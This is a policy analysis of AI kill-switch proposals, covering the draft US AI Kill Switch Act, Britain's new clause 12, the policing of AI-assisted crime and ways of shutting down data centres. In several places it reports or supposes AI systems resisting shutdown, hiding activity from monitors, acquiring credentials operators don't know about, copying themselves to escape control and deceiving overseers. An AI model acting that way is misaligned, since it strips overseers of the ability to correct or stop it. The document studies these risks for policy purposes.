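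Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary breaches and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the model after 25 days. The Secretary could impose a fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so in an urgent case the government would probably use a separate provision that lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene.

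### Whether a customer's crime counts

Four kinds of event would qualify as a covered incident, provided they occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that "a developer or operator" did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
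- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Suppose a criminal buys access to a covered model, gets past its safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital group's computers. The criminal intends the break-in but the provider does not, so whether the law treats the model's conduct as unintended depends on who its "operator" is, a term the draft does not define.

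One provision requires notice to each "operator or user", which suggests that the provider is the operator and an ordinary customer is only a user. On that reading, neither the developer nor the operator wanted the break-in, so the Secretary could call it a covered incident if the damage reached $100 million, and perhaps loss of control whatever the damage. But the draft also refers to companies that operate "a system that incorporates" a covered model. A group that builds its own attack software around a model, as the Chinese hackers did with Claude Code in 2025, would fit that description. The hackers' system largely did what its operators wanted, so it would be hard to call its conduct unintended.

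The draft's examples of loss of control favour the narrower reading. They include a model that disobeys its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, undermines monitoring or gains access to its own weights without permission. A court would probably hesitate to treat a customer's fraud as loss of control. Even on the broader reading, the Secretary would have to wait until the crime had happened, and the threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million would exclude most crimes unless they also counted as loss of control.

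Some misuse could still qualify under the items on concealment and sabotage. The item on concealment does not require the conduct to be unintended, so a criminal who told an agent to hide its work from the provider's monitoring might trigger the emergency power. Splitting a task across several accounts would not trigger it, because the customer rather than the agent would be hiding the work. The item on sabotage does not specify who must commit it, so it could cover an employee who blocked a shutdown.

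Rep. Ted Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to both the June dispute and the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, but neither would probably have qualified under it. The June jailbreak had caused no known harm and involved no rogue behaviour by the model. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, and OpenAI had not offered the prototype mainly responsible to outside customers. If the June dispute were repeated, the government would probably have to send another export-control letter.

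The duty to be able to suspend accounts deals with crime much more directly. It covers any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, "a violation of law" or a breach of the company's terms of service. No minimum level of harm applies. But the duty only requires companies to have the ability to suspend accounts, which large providers already have. The Secretary could order a suspension under the emergency power only after a covered incident, and nothing else in the draft clearly obliges a company to close an account because an official has identified it.

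If the department's rules required the company to use that ability, the government would gain a quick and precise way to act against criminals. It would also gain a say over who may use AI, including people who had broken a company's terms but no law. The draft lets the company appeal emergency orders but gives the suspended customer no such right.

### The bill's prospects

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the start of a new Congress in January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again. His position is improving because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post and will control the chamber. He also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down.

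Other proposals have had no more success in Congress. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that in September the Senate blocked a bill by the Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to install a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency. President Trump has spoken in favour of a kill switch, but before the elections he threatened to veto Democratic legislation. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring, because he thinks AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. Monitoring is particularly well suited to criminal misuse, since a provider must detect the misuse before it can suspend the user responsible.

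### The British last-resort powers

The British proposals explicitly cover human misuse. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with 11 supporters from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru benches and one independent. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in one.

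The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". The failure would also have to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment that also covers both autonomous and non-autonomous means.

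If a gang used AI to attack the electricity grid, a minister could act without determining whether anybody had intended the system's conduct. The minister could also act on a risk of catastrophe, before any deaths or a particular amount of damage. Under Lieu's bill, however, officials might spend the first hours of the same attack arguing about whether the gang was an operator or a user.

The clause would still miss some of the most likely culprits. It applies to an AI system that a data centre makes available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services. A gang that ran a private agent on rented machines would not be offering it to anyone else. Ministers could argue that the underlying model was widely available, but the clause does not make clear whether that would be enough.

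Its safeguards are stronger than those in the American bill. The Secretary of State would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. An operator could ask the High Court to vary or cancel the measures that officials took to enforce compliance, and the court could award compensation. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, set up a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. The regulations would also have to set out what a data centre must do before resuming operations.

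The British government turned down calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The objection in the title is that Britain could switch off its own data centres and still be vulnerable to systems built in the United States. This is a strong argument against relying on a British kill switch to contain a runaway system abroad, but a weaker one against using it to stop misuse on machines in Britain, where a minister's order would have force. Even there, ministers would need to show why police powers and a call to the data centre's owner would not be enough.

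### Who decides, what goes off and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The June directive and the two main proposals differ on these points.

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | New clause 12 |
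|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | US Commerce Department | US Secretary of Homeland Security | British Secretary of State |
| What goes off | Foreigners' access to two named models | A large commercial model, or part of its service | A data centre, or a widely available AI system in one |
| When | When officials decide that access needs an export licence | After a covered incident | When an AI-related failure poses a catastrophic risk |
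| Is a customer's crime covered? | Only if the customer is foreign | Doubtful | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| How a company can object | Negotiate, seek a licence or sue | Petition the Secretary or go to court | Apply to the High Court for relief from enforcement measures |

Each proposal would give the decision to a minister or department head, which creates a risk of favouritism. Anthropic received the June letter while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the letter was a punishment, but outsiders have no way to check when an order is secret and there are no published standards. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had asked that any power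 to block models come with protection against political favouritism.

What to shut off depends on the incident. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) recommend finding the least disruptive measure that will work, then identifying who controls it. To stop a malicious customer, they suggest blocking the customer's network address, restricting access to the model or disconnecting particular chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

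Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism applies less to new clause 12, which includes secure lines and exercises. The American bill would require companies to have the technical means to stop a system, but would not specify how an order should reach the right engineer outside working hours.

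The hardest choice in a law aimed at misuse is when to let officials order a shutdown. If they can act on suspicion alone, the power is fast but easy to abuse. Requiring them to prove first that a disaster has occurred is safer, but the order will usually come too late for the first victims. It could still prevent further attacks by the same group, though by then the provider will have its own reasons to act.

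A shutdown can also do harm. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) predicts that a compulsory switch would bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. This is hard to believe of a power to suspend accounts, but easier to imagine of a command that stops a model on which hospitals, banks and security teams depend, because a hostile state would have good reason to steal or imitate that command. A false order could do more damage as more people use the model.

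### Depending on another country's model

The June order showed users outside the United States that a foreign government could withdraw a tool they relied on without consulting them. Britain's status as an ally made no difference, even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, notes that the US and British governments had both reviewed the model before its launch.

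The way access returned also favoured Americans. The partial approval of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A British bank or hospital attacked during those four days could not have used the model, although some American firms could. New clause 12 would not have helped, because it would give a British minister no power to keep a system running, only to switch it off.

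Governments and companies can prepare by keeping contracts with several providers, but if those providers are all American, the US government can still order all of them to shut down their models. They could use Chinese models instead, but they would then depend on the Chinese government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that US export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading. If they are right, repeated orders like the one in June would mainly lead foreign customers to buy from other countries.

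The surest protection against a foreign shutdown order is to run the model on machines in the customer's own country, either under a licence that lets the customer hold the weights or with weights that anyone may download. But the provider also loses control of that copy, so fear of another country's kill switch may lead customers to run models without the controls that work best against crime.

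## What policing can and cannot stop

Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whether or not the intruder uses AI. Critics of kill switches conclude that the police should pursue the intruder and leave the model running. A banned user can switch to another provider or download an open-weight model, but a prisoner can't. An arrest also doesn't interrupt service for other customers. Police usually need a judge's permission for their most intrusive steps, so their powers are harder to abuse than a minister's power to order a shutdown.

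The weak point in this argument is timing, because the police can stop a crime in progress at only some stages of an investigation.

### From an account to an arrest

Investigators usually start with something the attacker left behind, such as a network address, a payment or an account name, and ask the relevant company for its records. In the United States, they can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, but they generally need a warrant from a judge to read stored conversations. They can get only what the company has kept, which may be very little if the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. If the company is abroad, the request often has to go through its government and can take months.

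The police can also search or seize the machines with a warrant. Greig (2026) describes in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* how the FBI disrupted the cloud servers behind FaceStealer, a North Korean scheme that had taken more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The hackers invited people to fake video calls and played recordings of earlier victims to make the meeting look full. Sometimes they added deepfakes, AI-made videos of well-known figures in the industry. They then faked a technical fault and offered a "fix" that installed malware. The FBI used a warrant to seize more than 900 webcam recordings and contacted many of the people in them.

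Police can stop whatever is running on a server by seizing it, so they already have an off-switch for any machine they can find and reach. They can seize suppliers' machines as well as attackers'. RedVDS, for example, rented anonymous virtual machines (computers that a customer controls over the internet) to fraudsters who used AI to swap faces and clone voices. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes how the company worked with Europol and police in the United States, Britain and Germany to seize the service's infrastructure and take down its marketplaces.

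Even without knowing a criminal's real name, a court can order the seizure of a website's domain name, and payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze money. An arrest requires the person's real name, a location and a local police force willing to act. Extradition normally depends on a treaty and on both countries treating the conduct as a crime. When a suspect is out of reach, a government can impose sanctions, which freeze any of the suspect's assets within its jurisdiction and forbid its own citizens and companies to deal with that person.

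### Storm-2139

Microsoft used the courts in this way against a group it calls Storm-2139, though as a private plaintiff. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* explains that members collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would do and sold access, with instructions for making harmful material such as non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

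In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website their operation needed. After the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members of the group speculated online about who the defendants were. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft then named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Claims Journal (2025) reported in late February that Microsoft was withholding the names of two more, in Florida and Illinois, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

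The lawsuit disrupted the group's business before Microsoft had publicly identified anyone, so legal action can interrupt a crime as well as punish it. Punishment was much slower. Two months after suing, Microsoft was still preparing to refer the case to prosecutors. British police could arrest a suspect in Britain, but Iran has no extradition treaty with the United States. The quarrels among members, which Microsoft takes as a sign of deterrence, do suggest that people were frightened, but they may start again under other names.

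A kill switch would have added little, since Microsoft could cancel the stolen logins itself.

### The Seoul arrests

On 26 October 2026 police in Seoul announced they had caught a group suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal data from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), the seven suspects had demanded a total of 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 of the organisations. Police had sent the alleged ringleader's case to prosecutors three days earlier, when he was already in detention.

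The break-ins began in September 2025. For nearly a year the ringleader looked for weaknesses with a website scanner (何, 2026, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*). On 31 August 2026 he started using an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that automates the test attacks companies usually hire experts to perform. He got into 60 companies in 44 days, compared with roughly 30 organisations in the whole previous year. Police said an attack on this scale used to take a complete hacking organisation.

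The police detained him within ten days of the end of that spree on 13 October. That is fast for a criminal investigation, but he had already broken into all 60 companies. If the coding agent's provider had suspended him halfway through, and he had found no replacement, perhaps 30 of them would have escaped. But somebody would first have had to notice him, and even after the arrests only 15 organisations had reported any damage.

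Police can also catch less experienced offenders. In July 2026 a 15-year-old in Japan faced charges of obstructing business after an attack on the entertainment company Bandai Namco Filmworks. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that the teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to develop the software used in the attack. Arrests like this probably deter others who live where the police can find them.

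Police also continue to run large operations against ordinary cybercrime. One of them recovered more than $105 million, according to The Hacker News' *INTERPOL Arrests 1,462 Suspects, Disrupts 10,909 Cybercrime Networks in Global Crackdown* (2026). Later that month, thieves took about 60 times as much from a single company.

### Unknown attackers and fast attacks

Attackers had also used Artex against South Korean banks. The break-ins came to light on 30 September 2026, and within a week investigators had found 33 network addresses the attackers had used. Smalley (2026) reported, in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, that the breaches had by then exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. The attackers were still unidentified on 7 October, when Lee (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's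 bank hacking crisis*, cited experts who warned that larger attacks might follow.

Investigating a cyberattack can easily take a week or more, and a network address often leads only to a rented or hijacked machine. But an AI-run attack can take only hours. The credential theft that Google reported in November 2026 took six, and police could hardly have identified the attacker in that time, let alone made an arrest.

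### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Just two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It linked the theft to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies responsibility, but if the FBI is right, the thieves work for the state that would have to arrest them.

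The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives Binance's own account. In June an engineer downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that store and trade its cryptocurrency. In September they posed as an employer and interviewed a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to complete a coding test that contained malware.

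On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They drained 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then moved on to other wallets. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

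American investigators could not easily reach the thieves, so they went after the money. The FBI and other agencies published the addresses the hackers were using and asked the industry to block them. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the hackers were by then moving the funds through thousands of apparently automated transactions. On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) that the government had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, nearly half the total. The government was also seeking permanent forfeiture of $1.1 billion.

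The authorities froze nearly half of the loss without arresting anyone or switching off any AI, which was a substantial achievement. The frozen money still had to be recovered, and the Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the $28 million recovered in early December as the first major recovery.

### What a switch could have stopped at Binance

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He said of the other steps, from the fake recruiter to the reused passwords, that "none of it required a model".

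According to the published account, a kill switch could have shut off only Binance's internal tool, and this would have made a difference only if done by 20 October. Binance could have turned the tool off itself if it had known hackers were using it. If the tool relied on an outside provider's model, that provider could have cut Binance off, but it would have seen only requests from a legitimate customer. The hackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have found another way into his colleagues' machines.

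By 29 October the hackers had the access they needed, so an order to shut down every commercial AI model in the United States would probably not have stopped any of the transfers. Binance had no kill switch for its own signing service. Suspending withdrawals did not block every transfer, and staff had to develop new procedures during the theft to revoke the hackers' authorisations.

The theft might still count as a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act if the tool ran on a model covered by the bill. Binance arguably operated the tool and did not intend the tool's actions, and the loss was 63 times the bill's $100 million threshold. Officials would then have had the authority to shut down the model, but its role in the theft had ended nine days earlier.

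### Finding out who rents the chips

Police could identify some attackers sooner if cloud companies that rent out AI chips had to verify each customer's identity and keep the records. Banks already check identity before they open an account. Investigators who traced an attack to a rented machine could then ask the company for a verified name. Today they may find only a throwaway email address and a stolen card.

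The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed such a rule in January 2024, which would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreigners who open or hold accounts. The law firm Baker Botts notes that it would also apply to the companies' foreign resellers and require reports to the government when foreigners use American services to train large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The other, which calls for the identity checks, dates from his first term.

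Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not legally import, and a newer American rule aims to stop this. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling them such access. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed an export licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

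The rule will probably force data centres outside the United States to look more closely at who owns their largest customers. It does much less to help police find a fraudster who rents a few chips through a shell company in Europe, because that customer would have no Chinese parent and use too little computing power.

Even the 2024 proposal would leave large gaps. It does not cover American customers, or foreign cloud companies that do not resell American services. Criminals could also present false documents, as the resellers of AI accounts already do, or break into an honest customer's machine. Identity checks would still make it harder to stay anonymous and give investigators a lead. They matter less for stopping an attack, since a cloud company can turn off a machine without knowing who rented it.

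### When it is worth interrupting the system

A conviction punishes one offender and may deter others, but it usually comes long after the crime. Cutting off a system can limit the damage during an attack, although the attacker can try again. A government that can secure convictions may still want to cut off a system when an attack is in progress and investigators know which account or machine it comes from but not who is behind it. It may also want to do so when a foreign state protects a known attacker. For example, a North Korean hacker has little reason to fear an American prison but still loses time when an American provider closes an account.

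An agent may also keep working after the police arrest its owner, who may be unable or unwilling to stop it. Some crimes would be so destructive that punishment could not make up for a late response. If someone were using a model to prepare a biological weapon, the authorities should cut off access first and build the criminal case afterwards.

In all these situations the sensible target is an account, a group of accounts or a machine. Courts can already authorise action against unidentified defendants, as the Virginia court did in the Storm-2139 case. An emergency version of that procedure, with a judge available at night to issue joint suspension orders to several providers, would give police most of the benefit of a kill switch. The procedure would not help against hackers who run their own copy of a model in a country that protects them.

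## Closing, cutting off or attacking a data centre

North Korean hackers can ignore an American court order, but their software still needs chips, and large numbers of chips need a building with a lot of electricity. Critics of kill switches treat shutting down that building as the last resort for every case that providers and police can't handle. If the threat is grave enough, someone can lock the doors, disconnect the cables, cut the power or, in a hostile country, bomb the site.

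Closing, cutting off or attacking a data centre is physically possible. How much it helps depends on whether the data centre belongs to a company that wants to cooperate, a company that refuses but has to obey the courts, or a hostile government. The Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues covers the two domestic cases, but it concerns runaway systems and American law, and only some of its findings apply to criminals and states.

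### Six steps, ending at the power supply

Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses to a runaway system in the order they should be tried. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. The right-hand column below applies each response to people who misuse AI.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail against a runaway system | Against misuse by people |
|---|---|---|---|
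| 1. Monitor the system | The developer or the firm that deploys it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Same problem, and nobody monitors a criminal's private copy |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its passwords voluntarily | The developer or a cloud company | The system holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about | Same problem, since criminals use stolen accounts |
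| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control | Same problem |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Usually easier, because the operator rarely has a stake in the crime |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | Many private companies control the routes, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Same problem, but police can seize the machines instead |
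| 6. Disconnect it from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses chips abroad | Same problem |

Agents in tests have already shown signs of getting past the first two steps, by evading monitoring and acquiring passwords and accounts their operators don't know about. The third step fails in the white paper's example of a private deployment, where the developer has no control over the finished agent. That agent also opens more accounts under the firm's verified billing arrangement, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It collects payments that look like consulting fees.

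A government would cut a data centre's power only if the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues think this could happen because the developer won't or can't act, because the system has turned the developer's own tools against it, or because people can't agree in time that they have lost control. They expect these failures to happen together, since a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. Human criminals are less able to do this because, although they may fool the provider, they don't usually write the records that the data centre's owner and the police rely on.

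The white paper bases its case for a power cut on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines, rather than on a threat to civilisation, because in such an emergency officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Critics may therefore be right that a government could always cut the power in the worst case. The difficulty arises just below that level, where most serious misuse falls. For example, an attack on a chain of hospitals is terrible, but few governments would send soldiers to an electricity substation over it.

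### When the operator wants to help

If a data centre's operator cooperates, officials do not need the utility company to cut the power. The operator's staff can end a particular job, disconnect one customer's machines or shut down a whole hall. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours without cutting the power. Closing an entire building is a worse option, particularly in a shared data centre, where dozens of unrelated tenants would also lose their services.

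A willing operator may have no reason to think anything is wrong. OpenAI failed for days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It has since overhauled its response system, and Axios reports that the company's goal is to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would not depend on an engineer's judgement. In June, an engineer saw an alert and decided that the test could continue. Automatic shutdowns will also sometimes stop harmless work, which is tolerable in a company's own tests but more serious on a service that hospitals use.

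In misuse cases, a victim or the police usually trace the attack to a rented machine and call the company that owns it. The company can turn the machine off in minutes and loses only one tenant's rent. The redundancy objection is strongest here, because the physical ability to stop the machine already exists. A statute could still ensure that someone answers the call at any hour, as the British proposal for ordering data centres to close would do.

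### When the operator refuses

Some operators will refuse to act. They may doubt the evidence, fear lawsuits from other customers or want the income. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of human extinction from AI, emphasises income: AI runs in corporate data centres, and companies dislike switching off what earns them money. It adds that companies that caught models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident. But those companies were developers judging their own products during tests, so this is much weaker evidence of how a data centre operator would treat a customer who turns out to be a fraudster.

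Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a company refuses to shut down a data centre, the realistic way to force it is through the courts, and that cutting the power is a weak backstop at best. American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that the law's drafters did not imagine a facility whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but by then the AI agent might have copied itself to another site.

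A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side. But the government needs a legal ground to ask for one, and with a runaway system it may be unclear who has broken which law. When someone uses a system to commit a crime, the legal ground is clear, and officers with a search warrant can seize the machines involved. The white paper's main legal finding, which concerns electricity law, therefore matters far less for misuse.

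The practical obstacles are harder to dismiss. Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes for a power shutdown, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Police also have trouble finding the machines, because a cloud company may divide one customer's work among several buildings, and some of the smaller sites that can run a model look like ordinary offices or warehouses.

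Cutting the network connection, the fifth step, would stop an agent from attacking anyone, but only if every connection were cut. A large data centre buys connections from several carriers, each a separate company with its own lawyers. An order that reached all but one would achieve little, because the software could send its traffic through the remaining carrier. With a warrant against the machines, officers need to find only one address, provided the attacker is using only one.

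Colgan and colleagues also qualify their whole analysis by noting that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. A criminal with a saved copy of a model and a second rental contract can also restart it elsewhere by hand, though more slowly.

### Why a power cut may not stop the computers

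Disconnecting a data centre from the grid does not normally turn it off. Batteries take over at once, then generators run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after their grid connections failed.

PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other mid-Atlantic US states, lists three large events in which data centres in the Virginia utility Dominion's area suddenly moved off the grid. In the first, on 10 July 2024, six electrical faults disturbed the voltage, and data centres using about 1,500 megawatts left the grid. According to the American Public Power Association, an investigation by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power to protect the computers, and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.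 An event of about the same size followed on 17 February 2025.

The largest of these data centre disconnections came on 22 July 2026. The lost demand was 3.8 gigawatts according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026), and about 3 gigawatts according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). Losing that much demand within seconds leaves the grid with more electricity than it can use. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported a voltage disturbance that reached from Washington to Chicago. The grid operator, PJM, brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. The chair of its operating committee complained that the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

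These events suggest that if officials knew only that a dangerous agent was somewhere in northern Virginia and disconnected the whole cluster from the grid, they would disturb the electricity supply of several states, and the agent would keep running on generator power. Disconnecting a single building would disturb the grid much less, but its generators would still start. To stop the generators, officers would have to enter the site, and once inside they could switch off the machines.

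American authorities have some power over data centres' electricity, but they acquired it to prevent blackouts. The Spokesman-Review describes a Texas law, signed in June 2025, that allows power cuts to data centres when the grid is short of electricity. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). That month, PJM received approval to curtail power to data centres and other large users "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*).

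PJM then proposed a standing procedure that would force data centres onto backup generators when supplies ran dangerously low, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. Such measures are contentious even for ordinary shortages. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported in October that federal regulators had rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden. An official might stretch one of these powers to cover a dangerous AI system, but a data centre can comply with most of them by starting its generators, which frees up electricity for other users and leaves all its computers running.

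PJM is considering standards that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. This makes sense for the grid, but it also means that grid engineers are working on how to prevent accidental disconnections, not on how to cut data centres off deliberately.

### Threatening a rival state's data centres

An American warrant does not bind a data centre that a foreign state runs for itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

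*Superintelligence Strategy* considers a state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task. The state could lose control of its system and endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps become strong enough to dictate to them. Rivals have reason to wreck the project either way, and a government that expects this has less reason to begin. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without inviting its own ruin.

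The threats would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, military strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider strikes on buildings probably unnecessary, but they rely on such strikes being possible. No one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried site would be difficult to cool and close to impossible to expand, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

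Much of the proposal is meant to keep the standoff from turning into a war. States would spell out in advance how they might respond at each stage. They would place large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would let a government show that a site runs only consumer services, so that a rival would have no reason to attack it.

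*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that this kind of deterrence could slow both sides down, but warns that AI projects may become very hard to hack or sabotage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They want states to develop better cyber options so that nobody has to use missiles, and they want formal understandings against fortification. That answer works better for physical fortification than for computer security, because a company has to improve its security anyway to stop criminals and spies from stealing its models, and no rival could reasonably ask it to stay easy to break into.

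The proposal's aim of deterrence also conflicts with its quieter forms of sabotage. Deterrence requires each side to know what the other is ready to do, whereas quiet sabotage is attractive because the victim may never notice it. Sabotage that looks like a software fault delays one project but doesn't deter the next. The trigger for action is also less clear than in nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is hard to mistake. A government would have to judge from spying or inspections that a rival's AI research had become intolerable, and it could be wrong. Inspections would lower that risk, but a state in a race for military advantage might not admit inspectors.

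Even if the scheme worked, it would do little about ordinary state misuse. It is meant to stop a bid for world dominance, and the threatened damage is proportionate to that aim. No government would believe a threat to bomb data centres over a disinformation campaign or a stolen database. After the October 2026 theft from Binance, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, the American authorities pursued the stolen money.

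### Why running a model is easier to disperse than training it

A large training run usually uses thousands of chips, which work best close together because they constantly exchange results. Disabling their data centre interrupts the whole run until the owner can restart it from a saved copy elsewhere. This gives a saboteur a few valuable targets that are hard to hide.

Inference requires much less coordination between chips than training does. A small group of chips can answer one request while another copy of the model, in another city, answers the next, without the two copies communicating. Suppose a state spreads its hacking agents evenly over ten sites. An attacker who destroys one site removes a tenth of the capacity, which the state can replace with spare machines. To stop the rest, the attacker has to find nine more sites and decide separately whether to use force against each.

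A state that wants to run millions of agents at once needs large data centres, and losing several would reduce what it could attempt. But a handful of machines can direct an operation like the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which had around 30 targets. The threat of sabotage therefore deters the building of new models far better than the misuse of existing ones.

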